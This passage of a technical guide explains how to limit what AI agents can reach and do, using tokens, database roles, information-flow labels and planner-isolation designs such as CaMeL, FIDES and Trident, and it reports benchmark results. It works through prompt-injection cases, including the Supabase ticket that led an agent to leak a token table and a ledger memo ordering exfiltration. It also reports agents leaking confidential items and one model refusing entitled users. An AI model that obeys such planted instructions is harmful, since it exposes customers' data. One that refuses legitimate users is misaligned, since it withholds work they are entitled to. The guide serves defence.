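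The retailer can find many of these faults before the gate goes live. Yu and colleagues replay new rules over records of past runs and count how often each rule would have refused a call in a run that ended well. In a simulated telephone company, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The language model turned this into a rule against requesting payment for overdue bills. The replay showed that this rule would have refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests. A person still has to judge high refusal rates, because a past run may have ended well despite a call that broke the policy.

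Once the gate is live, repeated denials under one rule are the main sign, and the retailer should count them by rule and by task. Workarounds are harder to see because they happen outside the agent. Heaton warns that blocking AI assistants altogether mostly pushes people to forward work email to personal accounts, where the company can't control it.

Suppose the retailer's gate refuses 80 refunds in its first month, and 60 of them are for parcels that arrived with one item missing. The rule allows refunds only for returned orders and lost parcels. Support staff soon find that marking the whole parcel as lost gets the refund through. Customers get their money, but the gate now relies on false records, and the delivery company receives claims for parcels it delivered. The retailer needs a new template for missing items, which limits the refund to the price of the item and allows each customer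 one such refund every 30 days without human review. Raising the £50 cap or dropping the check on lost parcels would not solve the problem.

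## Limiting access to databases, documents and mailboxes

A policy gate can fail because the agent gets round it, as in Kodathala's test, or because one of its rules is wrong. The database, document store and mailbox can each apply their own limits, which still hold when the gate fails. Those limits can only be as specific as the agent's login allows. If the login identifies the agent only as "support agent", the database cannot distinguish one customer's request from another's.

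### Three identities at the data store

| Identity the agent uses | What a hijacked run can reach | What the store's log records |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own login | Everything that person can open | The person's name, even if the agent acted |
| A shared service account | Everything that any of the agent's tasks needs | The account's name, but not who asked |
| The agent's own identity, acting for a named person | Only what both the agent and that person may open | Both names |

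Having the agent use the user's own login is the easiest option to set up, because that person's permissions are already set in the data store. But it gives the agent the ambient authority that made EchoLeak possible. If the log shows that Dana opened 4,000 customer records at 2 a.m., an investigator can't tell whether Dana or Dana's agent did it. This option isn't available for most of the retailer's work, because customers have no login to the order database.

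Service accounts suit software that does the same job every night. *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock) notes that they often have long-lived keys and broad permissions, and that the keys remain in memory, logs and settings after an agent finishes. Service accounts are still common. peteski22 (2025), in *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, found that the official tool servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe each start with one fixed credential, so everyone who shares a running copy acts as the same account. The blog attributes this to developers having no standard way to pass a user's identity to the service behind the tool.

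If the agent connects under its own identity and also names the person it is working for, the store itself can enforce the overlap of rights described in the previous section. That person is the customer for a portal ticket or a matched email, and the employee for a request in staff chat. When the agent is working for a stranger, it names nobody, so the store returns no customer data. But the store, or a service in front of it, has to handle two identities at once, and many older systems accept only one.

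### A credential for one task

An access token is a string that a program presents instead of a password. Under OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, an authorisation server issues these tokens. Two extensions to OAuth provide most of what a task-bound credential needs. For a refund on order 1042, the retailer could use them like this:

1. **Fix the task.** Before the model starts, code chooses the task template, looks up the verified customer and sets a time limit.
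2. **Exchange the token.** The code presents a token for the customer and asks the authorisation server for a narrower one. A customer who wrote by email never signed in, so the retailer's code has to vouch for them on the strength of the email checks.
3. **Record who acts for whom.** The new token names the customer as its subject and the agent as the current actor, in a field called "act".
4. **Bind the token to a key.** The program around the model holds the key and signs a fresh proof for each request.
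5. **Let it expire.** The token stops working when the task's time is up.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the exchange in steps 2 and 3. It allows impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the new token looks like the customer's own, so the log doesn't show the agent. The retailer therefore needs delegation, which identifies both the customer and the agent. The standard permits a narrower token but doesn't guarantee one, because the authorisation server issues tokens according to its own policy.

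The retailer's token for the order database might contain these invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | Customer 8812 |
| Actor | Support agent |
| Audience (the system that may accept the token) | Order database |
| Scope (the permission it carries) | Read orders |
| Ticket | 55310 |
| Expires | Ten minutes after issue |

Existing standards define every field except the ticket number, which the retailer has to add and configure its database to use. A separate token authorizes the refund and has the payment system as its audience.

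An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. Step 4 uses proof of possession (DPoP, RFC 9449) to make a stolen token useless without the key. According to Silverlock, the signed proof covers the request type and web address, but not the request body or the tool's arguments. A proof made for a £30 refund would therefore also fit a £300 refund sent to the same address. To prevent this, the code has to finalise the complete request, check it against the rules and send it unchanged. Proof of possession also doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent makes its request through the retailer's own program, which holds the key and signs.

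Expiry limits how long a leaked token is useful. If a run finishes in two minutes, a thief could still use its ten-minute token for another eight minutes. Developers are tempted to issue tokens that last all day for tasks that wait for a person. It is safer to let the token expire while, for example, a large refund waits for approval, and to issue a new one with the same limits once a member of staff has answered.

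### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the support agent asks a returns agent whether the warehouse has booked in order 1042. The code exchanges the token again, and the new token names the returns agent as the current actor, with the support agent nested inside as an earlier one. The new token should not grant any right that the support agent's run lacked. Even if the returns agent can normally read every return, here it can read only the return for order 1042.

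The nested names help an investigator, but a store shouldn't base access on them. *draft-mw-oauth-actor-chain-00*, an early proposal to extend the standard, describes earlier actors in a token as "informational only". The names are also weak evidence. Nobody signs each entry separately, so someone with two or more genuine tokens could recombine their entries into a delegation chain that never happened, as *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes. The authorisation server normally signs the whole token, so the attack presumably works only if a server accepts the recombined entries without checking them.

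*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same proposal, offers six ways to record a chain, some of which let others verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent these relationships in different kinds of token. Both are drafts, and Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) include delegation among the questions they put to industry for the US standards institute NIST in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

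Without waiting for a standard, the retailer can use its own code to start the returns agent as a new task, issue the token directly, and write both run numbers in a log that neither agent can edit.

### What the Model Context Protocol covers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tool servers, the programs that offer operations such as a database query. Its current rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and revised on 28 July 2026, make authorisation optional and apply only to servers that agents reach over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment, the settings it starts with. The Grafana and GitHub servers get their fixed keys this way.

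A server that follows the Model Context Protocol must reject any token issued for a different server, and it must not pass the agent's token on to the service behind it. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for that second connection. An earlier guide, the protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), explains that forwarded tokens can bypass controls such as rate limits and make it hard to tell callers apart in the logs.

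The rules also cover scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. If a token lacks the scope for an operation, the server refuses and lists what is missing. The agent's software can then request a token that includes the missing scopes, which is called step-up authorisation. It requests its old scopes along with the new ones, so permissions accumulate during a session. This saves the user from repeated consent screens, but the agent may well have read a stranger's text by the time the software makes the request. The retailer should refuse any step-up beyond the task template.

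The tool server still has to decide which rows an agent may read, which arguments the agent may supply, and which account to query the database with. A server can check the agent's token as the rules require and then run the query under an account that can read every customer's records.

Large organisations have had another option since June 2026, when the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension became stable (Carleton, 2026). The extension lets a security team use the company's sign-in system to decide which tool servers staff can connect to. Access to individual records still has to be limited by other means.

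### Read-only roles and row-level security

Databases give each login a role with its own rights, and an agent whose role has no right to write cannot change anything, whatever commands it sends. The restriction belongs in the database and not only in the tool server, because the server's own limits can fail. Datadog Security Labs found a flaw in Anthropic's reference tool server for PostgreSQL, since archived, that let callers run any database command even though the server was meant to be read-only. A read-only database role would still have blocked the writes.

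A read-only role can still read too much. Row-level security limits the rows it can read by adding a condition to every query on a table, for example that the customer number must match the current session's. A query for "all orders" then returns only that customer's orders. In PostgreSQL, if a table has row-level security switched on but no rules written, ordinary roles can't read any of its rows, so forgetting to write the rules doesn't expose data.

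Some roles skip the condition. By default these include the table's owner, administrators and any role with a special exemption. Developers often build and test with the owner's login, then give the same login to the agent because it worked in testing. A meaningful test uses the agent's own login to try to read another customer's order.

### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated the risk of such an exemption using Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases and publishes an MCP server for them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises the demonstration, which used a database containing support tickets and a private table of access tokens for other services.

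Pomerium's *when ai has root lessons from the supabase mcp data leak* describes a database that three parties used with different rights. Row-level security limited customers to their own tickets. Support staff could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables. A developer's coding agent, Cursor, connected with a credential called "service_role", which skips row-level security by design.

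The attacker opened a support ticket containing instructions for the agent. When the developer asked Cursor for the latest tickets, the agent could read those instructions, open the private table and copy its contents into the ticket as a new message, where the attacker could read them. Pomerium stresses that this broke no database permission, because the credential allowed every step. The human support worker, whose job was to read the same ticket, could not open the table.

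Willison observed that a single tool server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Read-only mode, which Supabase's documentation already recommended, would have blocked the message that leaked the data.

A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News that the company had begun wrapping query results in a warning not to follow instructions found in them, and that the published attacks had stopped working. The engineer called this a mitigation, not a solution, and complained that General Analysis had ignored the company's disclosure process and its messages.

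Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can leak data, and that warnings and classifiers had reduced but not eliminated the risk. It disputes that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, since the database still enforced it, but acknowledges that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. Both descriptions are accurate, because the database applied its rules correctly to a credential that was exempt from them. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

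Supabase advises developers never to connect agents to production data (a business's live records) and to use test copies or anonymised data instead. That is good advice for a coding agent, but a support agent can't follow it because it has to look up real customers' orders. According to Supabase's current documentation, read-only mode runs queries as a read-only database user, which is a firmer restriction than a setting in the tool server. Developers can also switch off groups of tools. Read-only mode doesn't stop data from leaving by any route outside the database, such as the agent's replies or web requests.

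### One ticket, one customer

The retailer, whose figures are again invented, has 200,000 customers. Its agent at first used a service account that could read all their records. The retailer replaced that access with a ticket-bound view. A view is a saved query that programs can read as if it were a table.

1. When a ticket arrives, code verifies the sender and attaches a customer number to the ticket.
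2. When the run starts, code opens a database session and binds it to that ticket.
3. The view returns orders, delivery details and earlier messages only where the customer number matches the ticket's. It leaves out columns the role doesn't need, such as dates of birth.
4. The agent's role may read the view but not the tables beneath it.
5. When the run ends, code closes the session and clears the binding.

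One hijacked run can now read one customer's records instead of all 200,000 customers'. To collect them all, an attacker would need a successful attack through each customer's ticket. Even if all 600 messages the retailer receives each day were successful attacks, each through a different customer's ticket, that would take 333 days. If the payment system accepts refunds only for the customer on the ticket, the £100 limit per customer also limits each hijacked run to £100 in refunds.

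The model has to be unable to change the binding. PostgreSQL lets an ordinary login change custom session settings, and developers often store the customer number in one. An agent that can write its own database queries could change the number and read someone else's orders. The retailer prevents this by offering only named operations, such as "look up an order", and by having code set the number from the signed token. Many programs also keep database connections open and reuse them to save time. If the code doesn't clear the binding between runs, the next run starts with access to the previous customer's records.

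By default, a PostgreSQL view reads its underlying tables with its owner's rights. The agent therefore needs no access to those tables, but the owner's exemption from row-level security can also apply. In that case, only the view's condition limits which rows the agent can read, so the retailer should test that condition separately.

A view also can't correct a ticket attached to the wrong customer. It would show the wrong person's records, so a sender who fails the checks must get no view. Some honest requests involve more than one customer. Someone who received a gift may ask about an order another person placed, or a delivery company may lose a van with 80 parcels in it. If 15 of the 600 daily messages are like this, staff can handle them. For the lost van, the agent could have a template with a view that counts affected orders by depot and shows no names.

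### Mailboxes, folders and search indexes

Mail services usually have separate permissions for reading and sending, but read permission often covers the whole mailbox. If the service offers nothing narrower, the retailer can create a separate mailbox and copy only support mail into it. It can also have the agent read mail through a small program that holds the login and returns only the messages in one conversation, folder or label.

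A label limits which messages an agent can read only if the agent can't apply the label itself. Otherwise, it can give itself access to any message. Automatic filters have a similar weakness. If a certain word in the subject line triggers the "support" label, a stranger who knows the word can get their own mail labeled. The label allows the agent to read a message but doesn't change the sender's trust level.

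Password reset emails are often the most dangerous messages in a shared mailbox. Anyone who can read one can take over the account, so the retailer should check that no other system uses the support address for account recovery.

Limiting an agent to certain folders tends to become less effective over time as employees add files. An employee who saves a file in "Returns" may not know that an agent reads that folder and quotes from it to customers. A retailer can give the agent a folder of approved help pages and make one person responsible for what goes in it.

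Search makes access harder to limit. A search index holds copies of text from many documents, so the permissions on the original files don't apply to it automatically. If a service account that can read everything builds the index, and the search doesn't check who is asking, any employee's agent can find a restricted file, such as a list of salaries.

An index can store a list of permitted readers with each document and use it to filter results, or the search can check permissions in the original store when the query runs. Stored lists are fast but go out of date. If HR removes Bob's access to a file at 10 a.m. and the index updates overnight, Bob's agent can still find the file for the rest of the day. Checking the original store takes longer. A reasonable compromise is to filter with the stored list first, then check the top ten results against the original store. Both checks have to finish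 before any text reaches the model, including titles and previews, because a title like "Redundancies, March" reveals sensitive information even if nobody opens the file.

Checks on the reader's rights protect colleagues from each other but not from strangers, as EchoLeak showed.

### An agent that answers several people

Silverlock describes a case in which Alice and Bob use the same agent in a shared channel, but only Alice is allowed to see revenue data. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks a question. The agent may answer Bob only from material that he could open himself. If Alice asks for the revenue figure, the agent may tell her, but not in the channel, where Bob would see it. The agent therefore has to consider the permissions of everyone who will see an answer, not just the person who asked.

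Giving each person a separate run is the safest way to enforce this. When Bob asks a question, a new run starts with Bob's rights and no text from Alice's run. The drawback is that the agent repeats work and can't use what it learned for Alice to help Bob. The code also mustn't reuse saved answers between them. Silverlock calls it an authorisation bug to serve Bob an answer computed with Alice's rights. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for agents with several users, applies the same idea within one shared agent by building a different view of the context for each user.

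The organisation can also limit the agent to what everyone in the channel may see. This suits answers that the agent posts to the whole channel, but it gets less useful as more people join. For example, twelve staff in a channel might all have access to 90 of 400 project documents. If a supplier joins as a guest, that number might fall to six. The code has to recalculate the shared rights whenever someone joins. Even then, the newcomer can scroll back to earlier answers, which may reveal too much.

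The most flexible choice is to give each item a confidentiality label that records who may receive it. Code compares the labels with the audience before an item enters the model's text, and again before an answer goes out. But the model blends its sources. If it has read a revenue sheet open only to Alice and meeting minutes open to Alice and another user, nobody can be sure which parts of the answer came from which document. The answer can therefore safely go only to people who could open every item in the text, which here means Alice. Under this rule, labels allow little more than giving the model only items that everyone in the audience can open, unless the system keeps items apart during the run. According to Silverlock, no widely deployed system is known to carry such labels all the way from search to delivery.

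For most organisations, the practical choice is to use the common subset for anything the agent posts in the channel, and a separate run with a private reply for anything else.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can be trusted to be discreet when they can see everything. In its 125 simulated office tasks, none of which involves an attack on the agent, an agent must find information for an employee and send it to someone, such as a manager or an outside partner. The employee is allowed to read all of the material, but some of it would be wrong to pass on to that recipient. Each task normally includes four items that the recipient needs and four sensitive ones.

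The nine models disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53.1% of the information the recipient needed. GPT-5 passed on 93.0% and disclosed sensitive information in 27.8% of tasks. When users listed the sources to consult without first removing sensitive ones, GPT-5's disclosure rate nearly doubled, and it passed on less of the needed information. Instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information lowered its disclosure rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it then passed on only 81.0% of the needed information.

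The exact rates may not carry over to current agents, because the models tested are more than a year old and other models simulated the office tools and judged the results. The effect of volume is more useful for setting permissions. Violations rose steadily as Fu and colleagues raised the number of items of each kind from one to twelve. Limiting the data an agent can see therefore helps even when the agent and its user are entitled to see more.

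*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, several of them from 2026. In one scenario, the agent controls access to a resource such as a salary database. An HR director is allowed to use it, while other people try to gain access, some by falsely claiming to be authorised. The privacy score measures how well the agent avoids unauthorised disclosure, and the utility score measures how well it serves authorised users.

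| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protected the data partly by refusing people who were entitled to it. GLM-5.3 came closest to both protecting the data and answering the people entitled to it, but even its score of 98.1 is low for a salary database that the whole company can query. Part of the problem is that the interfaces in the study had no separate role for each person, so the researchers put everyone's requests into one user message with names attached. The model had to infer from the text alone who had made each request, although the chat service had that information.

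Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, a weakness that single-question tests would have missed. Yang and colleagues conclude that leaks under social pressure make authorisation checks outside the model necessary. With such a check, the database refuses Bob's tenth request for the salary table as it did his first, because access depends on his account and not on the conversation.

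## Carrying trust levels through a task and narrowing permissions on the way

The database refuses Bob's request for salaries because of the account it came from. That check does not account for what the agent has just read, which often determines whether a tool call is safe. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent fetching a web page, which is normally harmless but unsafe if the address contains confidential data. A fixed list must either allow the site or block it, so it is either insecure or too strict.

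FLOWSH, developed at Microsoft, is a command line for agents. It records which files and sites each command reads and uses that record to decide whether the command's effects are safe. Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive sandbox that relied on fixed lists and asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office tasks, FLOWSH cut approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it cut requests by a factor of 22.5, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

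### Integrity and confidentiality labels

FLOWSH uses information-flow control, which labels data and checks the labels before an action. Besides the confidentiality labels described in the previous section, it uses integrity labels, which record how much the organisation trusts the data's source. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the rules for both kinds of label to two classic computer security models, Bell and LaPadula's for secrecy and Biba's for trustworthiness.

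*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses two integrity labels, "trusted" and "untrusted". The retailer can use its five trust levels instead, which makes each label a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is the trust level, from 0 to 4. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) also pairs a set of readers with a trust rank. One label is at least as strict as another if it allows no additional readers and its trust level is no higher.

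When a program mixes data labelled (R₁, t₁) with data labelled (R₂, t₂), the result gets the label

(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

When an agent combines data from two sources, only people who may read both sources may read the result. The result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted source.

A language model mixes everything it reads. The code around it therefore keeps one label for the whole run and updates it whenever new text enters the model's context. Every tool call that the model writes gets the run's label. Before the call runs, the code makes two checks:

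- Integrity: t ≥ m, where m is the lowest trust level at which the operation may run. This prevents consequential actions under untrusted influence.
- Confidentiality: D ⊆ R, where D is the set of everyone who will see what the call sends. This prevents data from reaching someone who isn't cleared for it.

Costa and colleagues explain what happens if an organisation uses only one of the two checks. With only the confidentiality check, an injection can still trigger actions, but it can't send data to the wrong people. With only the integrity check, data can go to someone its label excludes, but untrusted text can't have caused this, so the user probably intended it. Kim and colleagues describe a policy that lets data out if either check passes. This lets an employee deliberately send a file to an outsider but prevents a stranger's email from making the agent do so.

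### One ticket, label by label

In this invented case, a customer (C) emails the retailer from the address on file, attaches a PDF and asks for a refund on order 1042. S stands for the support staff. A refund requires a minimum trust level of 1. A reply has no minimum because code fixes the recipient.

| The agent reads | Label of the item | Label of the run afterwards | Refund | Reply to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
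| Standing instructions | (everyone, 4) | (everyone, 4) | Allowed | Allowed |
| The email's own text | ({C, S}, 1) | ({C, S}, 1) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Order 1042, without delivery notes | ({C, S}, 3) | ({C, S}, 1) | Allowed | Allowed |
| The attached PDF | ({C, S}, 0) | ({C, S}, 0) | Blocked | Allowed |
| A fraud note for staff | ({S}, 3) | ({S}, 0) | Blocked | Blocked |

"Allowed" means only that the labels permit the call. The policy gate still checks the order, the amount and the return record.

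The order record has level 3, but reading it doesn't raise the run above level 1, because the customer's email is still in the model's text. The PDF lowers the run to level 0, so the integrity check blocks the refund (0 < 1). The fraud note removes C from the readers, so the confidentiality check blocks the reply, which might otherwise tell the customer about the investigation.

Under the retailer's earlier rule, the attachment would have put the whole email at level 0. If code keeps the PDF out of the model's context until the agent needs it, the email's own text stays at level 1 and the refund can go through before the agent reads the PDF. Similarly, if Dana's note in a forwarded thread asks for a refund and gives the order number, the code can pass the agent only that note, at level 3.

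Warehouse staff read the staff channel and are not in {C, S}, so the confidentiality check also stops the agent from posting there once it has read the email. This keeps a customer's medical reason for a return private, but it also blocks useful posts. The retailer can make an exception for its fixed form, which has no free text. Security engineers call such an exception declassification, a deliberate decision to release data to people its label excludes.

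Labels also have to persist after a run ends. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday and receives a request on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Their system, SPA, stores each saved value with its label and restores the label when a later task uses the value. FLOWSH attaches labels to files for the same reason.

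### Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet

An organisation can also narrow permissions without working out a label for every value. The Agent Access Model, which Cloudflare published in August 2026, lets the organisation list in advance the events that reduce what a run may do. The model's Trust Ratchet applies these reductions, mainly to stop data leaks, and can only remove capabilities during a task.

The timing is the important part. An agent that has read a sensitive table and still has a way to send data out can leak the table before controls designed for human speed react. The Trust Ratchet therefore removes the way out before the model receives the data. Silverlock illustrates this with a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night:

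1. The scheduler starts the task with a ten-minute limit. The task may fetch the processor's report, read the two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post one summary to the finance channel.
2. The agent requests the report. The policy classes it as protected, so the code around the model holds it back.
3. The Trust Ratchet removes access to the processor and its support desk. The code stops any calls still in progress, and the network closes the affected connections.
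4. Every component that enforces the limits confirms the change. If one fails to answer, the report stays blocked.
5. The model receives the report and then reads the ledgers. A memo in one of them contains an injected instruction to send the full account history to the processor's support desk.
6. The agent tries to do so, and the code rejects the call. The network separately refuses a direct connection.
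7. The agent posts its summary in a fixed format that allows a status and totals but no free text.

A person's approval can't restore a removed capability during the run. Work that needs the capability has to start as a new task. Any protected data passed to that task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step lifts them.

Silverlock describes an architecture and reports no test results. Cloudflare sells network services that could host such controls, so it has an interest in placing them there. The design can still leak data if an approved destination is compromised, the output format is too broad, or traffic bypasses the controls. The memo in the example might also have led the agent to report wrong totals, which would fit the permitted format.

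The retailer could use the same approach for integrity: code would remove the refund operation just before an attachment enters the model's context. This needs only a short list of events, but it is coarser than labels. According to Silverlock, a broad policy will probably block some harmless work too. It suggests using those refusals to improve the templates for later tasks.

### Label creep

Labels only get stricter during a run, so one untrusted email makes the whole run untrusted, and the integrity check then blocks every consequential call. This problem, called label creep, is common because much of an agent's work starts with text from strangers. *Trident* (2026) explains why it is worse for agents than for ordinary programs. When a program makes a choice based on an untrusted value, only the steps inside that branch depend on the choice, and the program eventually leaves the branch.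 An agent chooses each step based on everything it has read, so the untrusted value keeps influencing its choices for the rest of the run.

Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affected task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and no attacks. An ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks and 93.3% of Slack tasks, but label checks reduced these rates to 37.5% and 20.0%. The rate for travel tasks barely changed, because many of them used operations that the policy allowed even in untrusted runs.

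The retailer avoids some of this loss because its refund rule relies on its own return and delivery records, so the agent seldom needs an attachment to decide on a refund. If the agent opened attachments first and 25 of the 60 daily refund requests had one, all 25 would go to staff. At six minutes each, they would take two and a half hours a day.

One way to reduce label creep is to estimate which inputs influenced the model's answer and combine only their labels. Costa and colleagues cite a method that then regenerates the answer from those inputs alone. A more common remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the planning model.

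### Separating the planner from the text

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers as variables, which the privileged model can use by name without receiving their contents.

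An attacker can still corrupt the data that a plan uses. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a plan that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address there, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. An attacker who posts a false address for Bob in the channel receives the message, even though the agent followed the right plan.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, addresses this weakness, which is partly why Willison welcomed it. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before either model reads any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Short functions written by people check those records before every tool call. In the example, a rule allowing messages only to addresses from trusted sources would block the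 call.

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. It can't revise its plan in response to an email, and it checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a program that lacks a required approval may fail after doing most of its work. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs and tell the model which path breaks a rule, so that the model can repair it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a programming language's type checker to reject unsafe programs. Its programs can call another agent after receiving a result, under the same or stricter limits, so the plan can change during the task. The paper reports higher utility than CaMeL on AgentDojo.

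Hiding text from the planner doesn't make the values in it trustworthy. Girrens and Wang's SPA also makes its whole plan before reading anything. On AgentDojo, its label checks reduced attack success to zero but lowered utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from legitimate plans that used an outside value in an important action, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

### FIDES: hide only what would lower the label

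Costa and colleagues describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns data, code shows the planner everything that would not change the run's label and replaces the rest with variables. For example, the planner might see that three emails arrived and when, but not what they say.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check the three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

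1. The agent fetches the emails, and code puts their text into variables.
2. The planner has an isolated model answer whether there is a meeting request. The answer can only be yes or no.
3. The planner reads that one word.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and guests into another variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable, without having seen the details.

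A yes-or-no answer taken from an untrusted email is still untrusted, but it is too short to carry an instruction. FIDES therefore includes the answer's type in its label. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer, or a choice from a short list, influence an action while blocking free text from the same email.

Costa and colleagues tested a version of FIDES without these restricted answers, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its checks off and none with them on, so hiding text was not enough by itself. With no attack under way, FIDES with checks completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four simulated workplaces, ranging from 41.0% to 59.0%. An ordinary agent averaged 42% with the same kind of checks and 84% without them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's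 lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

### Trident: limit how much the planner learns

*Trident*, from November 2026, is for tasks where a message legitimately determines what the agent does next. In its main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to handle the request in it and pay from the team account. The planner needs information from the email, but the email may contain an attacker's bank details.

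Trident uses three models. The planner chooses actions and never reads untrusted text. A data model reads that text but has no tools. A policy model writes the task's rules from the user's request, the tool descriptions and the administrator's own rules, before any model reads the email. Ordinary code, called the reference monitor, checks the output of all three.

For the caterer's email, the planner sends the data model a form with four questions. The first two ask whether the email contains an invoice (up to 1 bit of information) and which of three approved vendors sent it (up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits). The other two answers, the amount and a draft reply, come back sealed, so the planner can use them but not read them. The account number comes from the company's vendor record, so an attacker gains nothing by writing new bank details into the email. A rule caps the payment at $5,000,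 but a false invoice could still lead the agent to pay the wrong approved vendor or to pay too much within the cap.

The reference monitor counts the bits from these answers against an influence budget, β. A separate feedback budget, σ, covers what the planner learns from failed or refused calls. *Trident* proves that an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action, if the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay the same. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the course of action. The researchers checked the proof by computer.

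The limit restricts little when it is set high enough for real tasks. The median run on the researchers' own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model, and 24 bits allows nearly 17 million courses of action. The budgets were too high to stop any run in the main tests, so the low attack rates came from sealing the text, the written rules and human review.

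### Comparing the three systems

*Trident* tests all three systems on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, a benchmark it introduces. In AgentDojo, 20 of the 97 tasks require the agent to base its plan on what it reads, compared with 43 of the 45 in ReplanInject. The table shows results under attack, assuming that someone approves every request.

| System and model | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | ReplanInject utility | ReplanInject attack success |
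|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, GPT-4.1 | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| No defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 0.0% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, GPT-4.1 | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals, GPT-4.1 | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
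| FIDES with approvals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 0.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident, GPT-4.1 | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |
| Trident, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.4% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped nearly every attack, but completed few tasks that depended on what the agent read. Label creep also occurred in the arguments of calls. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data.

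FIDES, run with human approvals and Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed more ReplanInject tasks than Trident did. However, its planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of those runs, and from then on only human review protected the user. Trident also relies on human review, and made about one approval request per attacked ReplanInject run. If the reviewer rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no ReplanInject attack succeeded against either system.

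These results come from Trident's developers, on a benchmark that suits their design. They left out the newest models because those resist this kind of attack too well to show what a defence adds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without a defence, so the zeros for that model are not evidence that the defences work. With Trident, two further models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, completed 55.2% and 74.2% of attacked ReplanInject runs, and fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded on either model.

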